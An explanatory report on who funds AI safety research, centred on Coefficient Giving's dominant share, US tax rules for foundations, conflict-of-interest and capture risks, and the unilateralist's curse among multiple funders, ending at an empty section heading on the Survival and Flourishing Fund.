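# Governance and Concentration Risks in Philanthropic Funding of AI Safety Research

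## Who pays for AI safety research and what new donors can change

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The companies that build those systems do some of it, and government institutes have taken on more since about 2023. Nonprofits and university groups do much of the rest. They test models for dangerous abilities, train newcomers and draft rules for governments to consider. The nonprofits depend largely on donations, most of which have come from a few very rich donors. Much larger sums may now come from people who grew rich at AI companies, above all Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Sums that large can change who decides which projects go ahead, how well those people choose, and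 what applicants do to win them over.

### Why the work depends on gifts

Most safety research has no obvious buyer. If a researcher publishes a way to detect deception in AI models, everyone gains, including companies that paid nothing. Economists call this a public good, meaning that nobody can keep others from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. A company bears the full cost of its safety measures while the benefit spreads across the world, so each company and each country has a reason to wait for others to pay.

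Some safety work is sold commercially. *AI safety needs startups* makes the case for products that secure AI infrastructure, which large organisations will buy as they buy other security products. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 compilation of events and grants, counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety startups. But investors want a return, and published findings and draft laws rarely earn one.

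Government funding began to rise only around 2023, according to the same compilation, which lists $159 million from the UK's AI Security Institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA, and smaller sums from Canada, the United States and Australia. Its conclusion that governments have overtaken philanthropy is doubtful because it counts only itemised grants, about $335 million from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, lists nearly as much for 2025 in just one of its funds, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

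Public and corporate money also tends to carry conditions that exclude many nonprofits. AI Forge, a programme of two US government research agencies, accepts proposals only from American universities. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised British safety and security research $250 million worth of computing power over five years, but no money for salaries. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* records that the large AI companies set up a joint AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with just over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. As of November 2026, the fund had named no new grantees that year, and Manifund judged that it was winding down.

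Even generous company money might not be enough. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that companies favour research that suits their finances and existing strengths, and that outside researchers can dissent more freely. ARM Fund raises money to give to such researchers, so it has a stake in the conclusion. But it gives a fair example. The companies' joint fund concentrated on tests for dangerous abilities and on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and largely passed over alignment theory and other early-stage work.

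Many of the donors who filled the gap came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the giving that does the most good. Its followers consider how large a problem is, how much money can help and how few people already work on it. This led some of them to malaria nets and others to the dangers of AI, which hardly anyone was studying. *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes effective altruism as both a social movement and a method. People who share its outlook work at AI companies, at grantmakers and at the nonprofits that apply to them. As a result, many AI safety donors and grantees knew each other long before any grant.

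### From donor to researcher

An engineer with $10 million to give to safety research could fund a research group directly and do all the choosing and checking alone. Few people with demanding jobs have time for this, and several kinds of intermediary exist to help.

A private foundation is a charity funded by one donor or a small number of donors. The donor usually sits on the board or appoints its members, and staff propose grants for the board to approve. The best-known example in AI safety is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

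A donor adviser recommends grants, but the donor keeps control of the money and makes the final decision. Good Ventures gives largely on the advice of Coefficient Giving, which also offers a portfolio of suggested grants to other donors who give $250,000 a year or more. Longview Philanthropy does similar work for people giving at least $1 million a year. The adviser's power comes from choosing which grants to suggest, since the donor will probably never hear of a project the adviser leaves out.

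In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money and a manager chooses the grants, so each donor decides only whether to join. The Astralis Foundation in Britain and Sweden pools gifts from more than a dozen donors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which looks for urgent gaps, has made over 150 grants since 2023 with about one full-time employee. Some pooled funds are hard for outsiders to assess. Longview, for example, sends reports on its private funds only to donors, and explains in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that this lets the funds back riskier or confidential projects.

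In regranting, a donor gives selected people a budget each, and they choose which projects to fund on the donor's behalf. Manifund runs a public platform for this, where a grant can go through in days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes its main grants through a slower process with several judges, but it also gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick decisions.

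A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. In an example from the IRS, the US tax authority, a donor pays in $1 million, deducts the whole sum from that year's taxable income, and suggests recipients in later years. The law sets no general deadline for giving the money away. The sponsor legally controls the money and must be free to ignore the donor's suggestions, though in practice donors have considerable say. Americans held $326 billion in such accounts in 2023 (Leff, 2025, *Donor-Advised Funds Regulation*).

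Donors can combine these routes. The engineer might put shares into a donor-advised fund, ask an adviser where to give, and follow a recommendation to give to a pooled fund. The fund's manager might then support a nonprofit, whose director hires a researcher. The engineer makes two decisions in this chain, but other people decide what research takes place.

### What US tax law lets a foundation fund

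Most of the field's large donors are American, and US law sorts their recipients into two main types. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Donors can deduct their gifts to it, but it may not take part in election campaigns and may lobby only to a limited extent. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit and may campaign as long as campaigning is not its main activity (Chung, 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). Donors generally cannot deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4).

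A public charity, meaning a 501(c)(3) with broad support, can choose a numerical limit on its lobbying. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives this limit as a sliding scale that starts at 20% of the first $500,000 of the charity's spending and falls in steps to 5%, with a ceiling of $1 million a year. A charity that spends $2 million may put up to $250,000 of it into lobbying. Nearly all charities do not choose this test and must instead keep lobbying from becoming a "substantial part" of their work, a phrase with no fixed numerical definition.

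Legally, however, lobbying means only pressing legislators, or urging the public to press them, for or against legislation. Chung lists nonpartisan research and testimony at a legislature's request among the activities that generally don't count as lobbying. For example, a charity can publish a study of who should pay when an AI system causes damage, but it starts to lobby when it asks senators to vote for a liability bill.

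Private foundations face tighter rules. Section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code puts a 20% tax on money a foundation spends on lobbying and several other uses. A foundation may still support a public charity that lobbies if it does not earmark the grant for lobbying. For a single project, the IRS's *Specific project grants* limits the foundation's funding to the part of the budget that is not for lobbying. If a project costs $500,000, including $100,000 for lobbying, the foundation can give up to $400,000.

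A private foundation can pay a 501(c)(4) only for charitable work, never for lobbying, and must supervise the grant. According to Alliance for Justice's *Can a Private Foundation Make a Grant to a Non-Public Charity?* (2024), the foundation looks into the group's managers and past grants, signs an agreement that requires the group to repay misspent money, and collects yearly reports.

Lobbying groups therefore depend heavily on individuals who will give without a deduction. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 essay addressed to such individuals, calculates that a $1 million gift to a 501(c)(3) costs a donor with an income of $5 million $658,750 after federal tax relief, so the same sacrifice would buy $658,750 of lobbying. The essay compares the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, a leading safety group, spent on lobbying in 2025 with more than $100 million from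 the AI industry. The tax explanation looks incomplete, however, because advocacy groups with 501(c)(3) status, which foundations can lawfully support, are also short of money, according to a reader's reply. Large funders' dislike of advocacy may matter as much as the law.

### The donor who cannot check

A donor to AI safety research does not use what the money pays for, so the donor may not notice bad work the way a homeowner notices a leaking roof. Years can pass before anyone knows whether a method for controlling AI systems works, and if no disaster comes, it may never be clear who deserves the credit. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one person (the principal) must rely on another (the agent) who knows more about the work and may have different aims. The problem repeats in philanthropy because the donor cannot fully check the adviser, who cannot fully check the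 nonprofit's director, who may not be able to judge a specialist's results.

The legal safeguards address a small part of this problem. Grant agreements and annual reports can show that the money went to the agreed purpose, though the foundation may be relying on the recipient's own account. They don't establish whether the research was good or whether another team would have done better with the same sum. For that, donors and the advisers rely on reputation and the opinions of people they already trust.

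### Three ways it can go wrong

Capture happens when a funder, adviser or grantee comes to serve the interests of a group it should judge independently, whether or not anyone intends it. An established network can steer a new donor. Suppose the engineer asks a colleague for advice, and the colleague suggests an adviser, who recommends two groups run by old friends. Everyone is sincere, but nobody mentions a stronger team in another country. A donor's interests can also shape a grantee's work. Suppose the engineer still owns shares in an AI company and pays half the budget of a nonprofit that examines such companies. The engineer asks for nothing, but the director picks a gentler topic for the next report.

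The engineer's shares are a conflict of interest, a personal, financial or social stake that could bias a decision or a finding. Capture occurs if that bias takes hold. The obvious remedy for capture in one direction can worsen it in the other. A donor who distrusts the advisers and chooses alone keeps the network from steering the decision, but each grantee then has one person to please.

The way large funders find projects makes it more likely that a network will steer their grants. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, and neither Longview nor Astralis had an open call for applications in November 2026, according to Manifund. This is reasonable because sifting through hundreds of weak proposals takes staff time, but it also means that an unknown researcher must first get somebody's attention.

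Inexperienced donors may choose worse grants. A founder might, for example, hear a brilliant talk and give $5 million to a two-person group that has never spent more than $200,000 in a year. The group might then hire fifteen people in a few months, with nobody who knows how to manage them, and stop doing its original research. Kat Rosqueta, who directs a centre on philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer that people busy with careers in technology have an "ignorance gap" about the problems they want to solve. The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar doubts that effective altruist advisers are as well informed as they think, and would be glad to see Anthropic's staff spend money on improving their own industry, which they understand better than almost anyone. But an AI engineer may well understand the industry without knowing how to give money well.

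The remaining risk is influence-seeking by applicants, which is effort spent on winning a funder's favour that adds nothing to the research. For example, a researcher might move to the donor's city, spend two evenings a week at the right parties and rewrite a sound proposal in the donor's favourite vocabulary instead of running experiments. Some fundraising work is useful, since writing a clear plan helps the donor choose and often helps the researcher think. Extra polish or networking is wasteful when it improves only the odds of a grant, and larger grants make it more tempting.

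### The case for new money

The fullest argument for more donors comes from Coefficient Giving, the funder with the most influence to lose. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the organisation admits that it and Good Ventures supply a large share of the field's philanthropy and that other funders could correct their blind spots. For example, it was slow to see that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, but the Tactical Opportunities Fund, an independent funder, partly made up for this mistake because it was already paying for some of that research.

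Good Ventures also won't support some projects, including certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Who funds a policy group affects how well it can do its job. A group lobbying in Brussels benefits from visibly European donors, and a group on the American right benefits from donors on the right. Many grantees want less than half of their income to come from any single source. If a group keeps to such a limit, a dollar from a new donor can let it accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures.

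Coefficient Giving estimates that it can usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. However, Coefficient Giving is looking for donors to advise, and it publishes no calculation with the estimate. It also estimates that climate philanthropy is about twenty times the size of AI safety philanthropy. That comparison supports more giving only if the dangers are comparable and good AI safety projects need funding.

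It is hard to tell from outside whether good projects are waiting for funding. Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, a group that pressed Congress for strong safety laws, appealed publicly for money when the usual donors declined to renew its funding. Green-Lowe wrote that the group would close unless it received new money within 30 days. The donors' refusal might reflect a blind spot shared by all the established funders, or a sound judgement that other work deserved the money more. A donor with separate sources of information could at least have assessed the group again.

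The independence of that second look matters more than the number of funders. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in 2025 from several backers, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Having several backers makes it safer than a group with only one if a backer leaves. But funders can share people, information or views, and then they tend to make the same choices and the same mistakes. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, joined the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a second donor in 2026, and the head of the Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences.

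A new donor can offer applicants a different route to funding. In September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund that takes applications from anyone, anywhere, and aims to give a first response within 21 days. Giving rose steeply that year, but new donors like Beckers were still rare. According to the forum edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

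## Coefficient Giving and dependence on one large funder

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007 to look for charities that do unusually much good per dollar. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. The two organisations formed a partnership that took the name Open Philanthropy and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grants in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

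Good Ventures makes the final decision on the grants that Coefficient recommends. In the early years, staff got approval by emailing Cari Tuna. Staff later made more decisions on their own, until Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, became more closely involved again around 2024. The couple intend to give away the vast majority of their wealth while they are alive. By late 2025 they had given over $4 billion through Coefficient to causes ranging from malaria to farm animal welfare.

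AI has become a much larger part of Coefficient's giving. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the total for 2026 is on course to pass $1 billion. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

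### How large the share is

Manifund keeps a table of the main AI safety funders. In millions of dollars, it stood as follows on 1 November 2026:

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | adviser to Good Ventures and others | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | donor adviser | 60 | 200 |
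| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | pooled fund | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | grant process with several judges | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | similar process, launched in 2026 | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | pooled fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
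| BlueDot Impact | training organisation that also makes grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers's fund | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | public regranting platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |
| **Coefficient's share** | | **72%** | **54%** |

Many of these numbers are guesses. The $409 million for Coefficient combines two of its funds, and the smaller one, worth $85 million, covers global catastrophic risks in general. Without it, Coefficient's share for 2025 falls to about 67%. Astralis was already making grants in 2025 but has no figure for that year. Counting those grants would lower Coefficient's share by a few more points. Longview's $200 million for 2026 was a target in hiring materials that it has since removed. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an extrapolation from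 about $130 million in grants that it was finalising in June, and by November it had named no recipients. If it gives only the $130 million, Coefficient's share for 2026 rises to 58%.

Some money is also counted twice. For example, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot makes its own grants. Manifund thinks this overlap is too small to change the overall picture, which is fairly robust. Coefficient supplied about 70% of the funding in 2025 and will probably supply a little over half in 2026. Its share is falling even though its giving is more than doubling, because other funders' giving is growing faster from a low base.

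The share that comes from the Moskovitz fortune is slightly higher when counted by donor, because Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round and part of the first round at Lightcone Commons. The $29 million alone raises the share to about 56%. All of this money would be at risk if the fortune shrank, but if Coefficient's staff misjudged a project, the judges at the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Lightcone Commons could still fund it with Moskovitz's money.

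### What happened when Good Ventures withdrew

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which it did not list publicly. Together they made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It told the affected grantees first, apologised to them, and stressed that the decision was not a judgment of their work.

Open Philanthropy had passed on news of the funding policy in the forum discussion *An update from Good Ventures*, where readers assembled a partial list of the areas it excluded. The list included wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, and "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong. He reported that Lightcone had also become ineligible, although it works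 on AI safety, and described the policy as a blacklist of methods and associations.

The official reason was that expansion had overextended the foundation's leaders. Moskovitz joined the discussion and explained that every grant uses up a donor's attention, tolerance for stress and political standing, which run out before money does. In 2019, for instance, the couple gave to a group that years later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. Many people there still hold the couple responsible for Boudin, though Moskovitz did not vote for him. Moskovitz thought an intermediary between donor and grantee would not have helped, because outsiders trace the money back to its source.

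Moskovitz saw some value in digital minds research, but feared it would make people think that worries about AI depend on machines becoming conscious. He wanted a different donor to fund it, someone with the conviction to defend it. He objected when readers reduced his reasons to public relations.

Moskovitz gave another reason, which bears on how well a donor can check an adviser. Good Ventures had first tried to remove only the individual grants that caused trouble, but this failed because he could not connect his impressions of a project when it was approved with how it later turned out. Few donors have employed so many specialists for so long, yet he still could not tell which of their recommendations he would regret. He had also disagreed with too many outcomes to defer to his staff: "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either."

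The effect on grantees depended largely on whether other funders were interested. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had used this money for much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, agreed to support Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026. According to the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures…*, other animal projects had no secure funding, and some replacement money for research on digital sentience came without long-term commitments.

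Open Philanthropy had made a narrower cut to Lightcone's funding in 2023, when it recommended $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and exploratory projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. Among the projects it stopped supporting was Lightspeed Grants, a system Habryka had been building so that more donors could give away money without going through Open Philanthropy. Habryka had asked for development costs, and said that Open Philanthropy refused after six months of delay, without having asked how much the system would cost. One reader thought the refusal was natural because the system already had a rich backer in Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz regretted that his advisers might have discouraged an alternative to themselves, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time.

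Some of these funding restrictions have since eased. In October 2025 Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, announced that Good Ventures would once more consider funding work on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy groups and research on humanity's long-term future. In 2026 Moskovitz became one of the first funders of Lightcone Commons, which Habryka started.

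By Good Ventures' own measure the episode was small, and no whole programme closed. But 5% of a very large donor's giving can be nearly all the money in a small field, and a digital minds researcher who lost a salary in 2024 could not wait for the policy to change the following year. It is hard to fault a donor for declining to fund work he does not believe in, and any of the smaller funders in the table could have done the same without attracting much notice. The harm came from the lack of a comparable funder to replace Good Ventures.

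The less visible harm may have been to projects that people were afraid to propose. Habryka described a chilling effect on people inside and outside Open Philanthropy, and Moskovitz accepted that it existed and offered to try to reduce it. But he declined to give all his reasons, because in his experience each explanation started another argument. His reluctance is understandable, but grantees who don't know which projects are unacceptable have reason to avoid any that might be close.

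### More money than people to give it away

Coefficient's staff have complained for some time that they cannot investigate grants fast enough. The clearest figures come from *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025). Jake Mendel works on Coefficient's technical AI safety team, which made $40 million in grants in 2024 and was about to pass $140 million for 2025. Over that year its headcount tripled and its volume of grants roughly tripled. Mendel judges that impact per dollar stayed about the same. This suggests that good projects had been going unfunded because nobody had time to investigate them, since the new staff would have had to settle for worse projects if good ones had been scarce.

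Even after the tripling, the team had only three grant investigators, each responsible for about $47 million. Mendel had been the last candidate left in his hiring round, and the post would have stayed empty if he had declined.

It is less clear how much a funder's opinion of its own grants can establish. The same people choose the grants and then assess them, Mendel was writing to attract applicants, and most of the 2025 grants were too recent to have produced much research. At best, the claim shows that staff did not feel they were lowering their standard as spending rose, but it cannot show that the standard was right. Their impression is still useful, because people under pressure to spend often notice when they start approving grants they would once have turned down.

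In a comment under Mendel's post, one reader doubted this, writing that most of Coefficient's grantmakers lack a detailed understanding of the hardest parts of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. If so, impact per dollar could look steady to Coefficient while the most important work went unfunded. In a fairer test, outside specialists would rate a mix of funded and rejected proposals without knowing which were which, then assess the same projects again three years later. Coefficient has published no such test for these grants.

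Mendel's best example has the same weakness. A researcher, Jason Gross, asked for $10,000 of computing power. Mendel encouraged Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, to try to found something more ambitious, and gave them $1 million to do it. They started Theorem, a company that checks software by mathematical proof, and it soon raised money at one of the highest valuations in its group at the startup programme Y Combinator. The founders say they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant. This is good evidence that a grantmaker can cause a company to exist, but a high valuation is little evidence that the company makes AI safer.

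By May 2026, the complaint about a shortage of grantmakers had grown stronger. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026), one of Coefficient's longest-serving AI grantmakers, estimated that a new recruit to its AI teams would move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one person fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year. Muehlhauser had to extend the hiring deadline because there were too few applicants.

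The writer Scott Alexander, who sometimes serves as a judge for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not persuaded. He said he could name five organisations on the spot that could each use another $10 million. The fund's part-time judges spend a month or two on the applications and then direct millions of dollars. Alexander argued that Coefficient could do the same if this approach works, and that the fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

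Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may have an unfilled budget for several reasons. It may be holding out for money from other donors, or it may be able to use more money well, but not well enough to clear Coefficient's bar. Coefficient may have funded it recently and lack the time to reconsider it, or may not yet have reached it in the queue. Only the last two reasons are shortages of staff. Coefficient chooses its bar, and lowering it would remove some of the shortage. Muehlhauser's stronger point was that most new staff time would go into deciding what the field lacks and finding a founder to build it, which takes far longer per dollar than answering applications.

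Muehlhauser added that some senior and specialist roles need years of experience but that generalist roles often suit recent graduates, and he named four colleagues Coefficient had hired as recent graduates. Another reader observed that all four had studied at Harvard or Oxford. A funder that recruits from so few universities may well run out of suitable candidates.

Coefficient has since tried to get more done with each staff member. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it agreed to give $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. They include its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. But its leaders still call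 staff time the main limit.

Making grants quickly has advantages, because an applicant who waits six months may take another job, and organisations need time to grow before they can use larger sums. But people usually worry that inexperienced donors will give large amounts quickly to new groups after few checks, and Coefficient now does some of this deliberately. Its decade of practice and private information about its grantees should help, though $160 million is a lot to risk on any organisation without a track record.

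### The case for a second Coefficient

Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, asks them to compare a 2027 in which Coefficient Giving is twice its present size with one in which there are two separate organisations, each as large as Coefficient is now. He prefers the second.

Lewars's argument starts from monopsony, a market with a single buyer. A mine that is the only employer in a valley, for example, can pay low wages because the miners have nowhere else to work. Coefficient isn't the only funder, but Lewars considers the number of funders less important than what would happen to a grantee if the largest one left. Many grantees could not find another funder big enough to replace it.

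Dependence on one large funder can change a group's behaviour before the funder withdraws any money. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Spending a few hours guessing the answer may be ordinary prudence. But if the group chooses its research based on that guess, a single programme officer's opinion is influencing organisations that were supposed to think for themselves, without the officer asking for this or even knowing about it.

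The comparison with a mine fails on wages. A dominant employer gains by holding wages down, but Coefficient has been urging its strongest grantees to raise salaries and spend more. Its power affects which work the field produces much more than the price it pays for that work. A second large funder would therefore help mainly by having different priorities.

Lewars adds practical reasons. Scandal or financial loss at one organisation could damage the whole field, as the sudden end of the FTX Future Fund in 2022 did on a smaller scale. The same staff also cannot easily judge both a $100,000 trial and a $100 million expansion, which call for different amounts of checking and different attitudes to failure. A dominant funder's own investments are a separate concern, because they could bias grants across much of the field. Since October 2026, Coefficient's stated default has been that when it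 or Good Ventures invests in an AI or biosecurity company, the shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation and neither funder keeps a stake. This should prevent Coefficient's AI policy grants from raising the value of its own investments.

Lewars also doubts that a large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, and concludes that money sent to Coefficient would pile up unspent. This argument is weaker now that Coefficient's AI safety commitments are on course to nearly triple in 2026 after doubling in 2025, although the limit was a rule of thumb for whole organisations. If Coefficient can spend the new money, donors lose a practical reason to give elsewhere, and the concentration that worries Lewars gets worse.

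Lewars would benefit if donors followed his suggestion to spread their money among advisers and medium-sized funds. He runs an advisory firm, Ultra Philanthropy, and manages a small global health fund that he would like to see grow from $3 million a year to between $50 million and $100 million. He discloses this interest and asks readers to discount his view accordingly. The discount should apply more to his suggestion to donors than to his argument about grantees with no other funder, which does not depend on who makes it.

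There are several objections to creating new funders. Experienced grantmakers are so scarce that a new organisation would probably hire them from Coefficient, which might leave two weaker funders with the same opinions. Inexperienced grantmakers will choose worse grants for some years. Two funders may unknowingly pay for the same project, and avoiding this takes time. Lewars accepts these as short-term drawbacks, and thinks new funders could recruit from outside the usual circles, for example among the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs.

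In the 2024 discussion, a reader who favoured more funders pointed out another drawback of having them. Good Ventures worries about how its grants reflect on everyone else in the field, and a new donor may not. When money comes from many sources, nobody can stop a project that embarrasses or endangers others in the field.

### How more funders can make a bad grant likelier

This last worry is called the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each carry out a project alone, it goes ahead if even one of them decides to do it, and that person is likely to be whoever has most overestimated its value. In AI safety, the project might be a study that reveals how to remove a model's safeguards, or a clumsy campaign that turns legislators against AI safety as a whole.

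Suppose each funder judges such a project independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly backing it. With n funders, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. With fifteen funders, the project has a 54% chance of being funded, even though each funder still has only a 5% chance of making the mistake.

By the same arithmetic, good projects benefit from having more funders. If each funder has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, which is plausible when staff are short of time, then 40% of good projects get nothing when there is only one funder. With two, both must make the mistake, so the share falls to 16% (0.4 × 0.4). With five it is about 1%, and with fifteen roughly one in a million.

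The first few additional funders therefore bring most of the benefit, while the risk of funding harmful projects keeps growing. With two funders instead of one, 24 more of every 100 good projects get funded, as do about 5 more of every 100 harmful ones. With fifteen instead of five, only 1 more of every 100 good projects gets funded, along with 31 more of every 100 harmful ones. The best number of funders depends on how common harmful projects are and how much damage they do. If good projects are ten times as common as harmful ones, but each harmful project does ten times as much damage as a good one does good, the best number on these figures is three, four is almost as good, and fifteen is worse than one.

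These sums assume that funders judge independently, which they don't. Suppose that half the time they all follow one shared opinion, perhaps because they have asked the same expert, and otherwise decide separately. The results for both cases are:

| Number of funders | Harmful project funded, independent | Good project rejected by all, independent | Harmful project funded, half shared | Good project rejected by all, half shared |
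|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% | 7% | 28% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% | 14% | 21% |
| 15 | 54% | almost 0% | 29% | 20% |

Shared opinions weaken the curse, since fifteen funders who think alike make fewer separate mistakes, but they also remove much of the benefit of having many funders. At least 20% of good projects now go unfunded however many funders there are, because half the time a single error shuts a project out everywhere. If the funders always agreed, fifteen would do no better or worse than one.

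The 5% and 40% are invented, and real funding is more complicated. A small donor may be unable to pay for a harmful project alone, and a rejected applicant can return with a better plan. Still, the numbers support Lewars's answer to the objection. He wants a handful of large professional funders who talk to one another, and expects fewer than fifteen. The numbers also suggest that a funder who learns a project could be dangerous should tell the others, since this reduces the curse with little downside. But if the funders also exchange opinions on which ordinary projects look promising, they risk acting like a single funder again.

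The established funders already have many ties to one another. Coefficient gave Longview early support and refers donors to it. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, along with a grant to run it. BlueDot offers to introduce its grantees to Coefficient and Longview. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences, moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July. Because of these ties, the thirteen rows in Manifund's table represent fewer than thirteen independent opinions, though none of this is improper and much of it saves applicants time.

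### When the largest funder asks for company

In its 2025 appeal for more funders, Coefficient Giving estimated that an outside donor's dollar can do "2-5x" as much good as Good Ventures' last dollar, but it did not show how it reached that figure. Many grantees limit how much money they take from a single source, which could produce such a figure because each outside dollar would let them accept another from Good Ventures.

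Suppose the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety does 1 unit of good, and a dollar at one of these grantees does v units. If an outside donor gives a grantee $1, and Good Ventures moves $1 there from its least valuable grant, the two dollars do 2v units of good, but giving up the other grant loses 1. The outside dollar therefore adds 2v − 1 units, which is 2 if v is 1.5 and 5 if v is 3. A grantee needs to be only moderately better than Good Ventures' weakest grant for the estimate to hold, provided that the match really happens. Where a group has no such limit, or has already reached its target, the outside dollar adds only v.

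This advantage comes from the money having a different donor, so a donor gets all of it even by following Coefficient's recommendations exactly. Correcting Coefficient's blind spots requires a donor who sometimes disagrees. Coefficient offers help with both. It designs individual lists of grants for donors in areas where it thinks diversity matters, and has praised the Tactical Opportunities Fund and Longview for working independently. Six weeks after the appeal, however, it also turned its own programmes into funds that other donors can contribute to, with Coefficient choosing the grants.

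Outside donors have so far mattered more to Coefficient Giving's other causes than to AI safety. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, twice as much as in 2024. By the time of the name change, most of the money outsiders had given on its advice had gone to global health, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. That could change quickly. Coefficient was advising more than twenty individual donors on AI safety in October 2025, and the following May Muehlhauser wrote of dozens, some with billions to give. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Berger expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Some of Anthropic's donors may bring their share to Coefficient. Its staff could then direct a growing share of the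 field's money even as the portion from Good Ventures shrank.

Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed about whether such an arrangement could ever be independent. Habryka expected Coefficient's staff to keep protecting Moskovitz's reputation even when spending another donor's money, and thought that anyone with more than about $200 million to give should hire some of them away and start a separate organisation. Moskovitz answered that he had influence only because there were no other large donors, and that he would gladly leave the board if others came. Coefficient does recommend some groups that Good Ventures will not fund, including conservative ones, to outside donors, which counts in Moskovitz's favour. It would be a harder test if a large donor wanted to support something that Moskovitz thought would damage the rest of his own giving.

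## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the cost of competing for grants

Even many funders tend to make the same mistakes if they listen to the same advisers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, has received most of its money from one donor, Jaan Tallinn, but several judges choose its grants, and they do not have to agree. The fund combines their opinions through the S-process, which it says Tallinn developed with Oliver Habryka and the AI researcher Andrew Critch. The "S" stands for simulation, because software shows where the money would go before Tallinn commits any of it.

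### From opinions to grants

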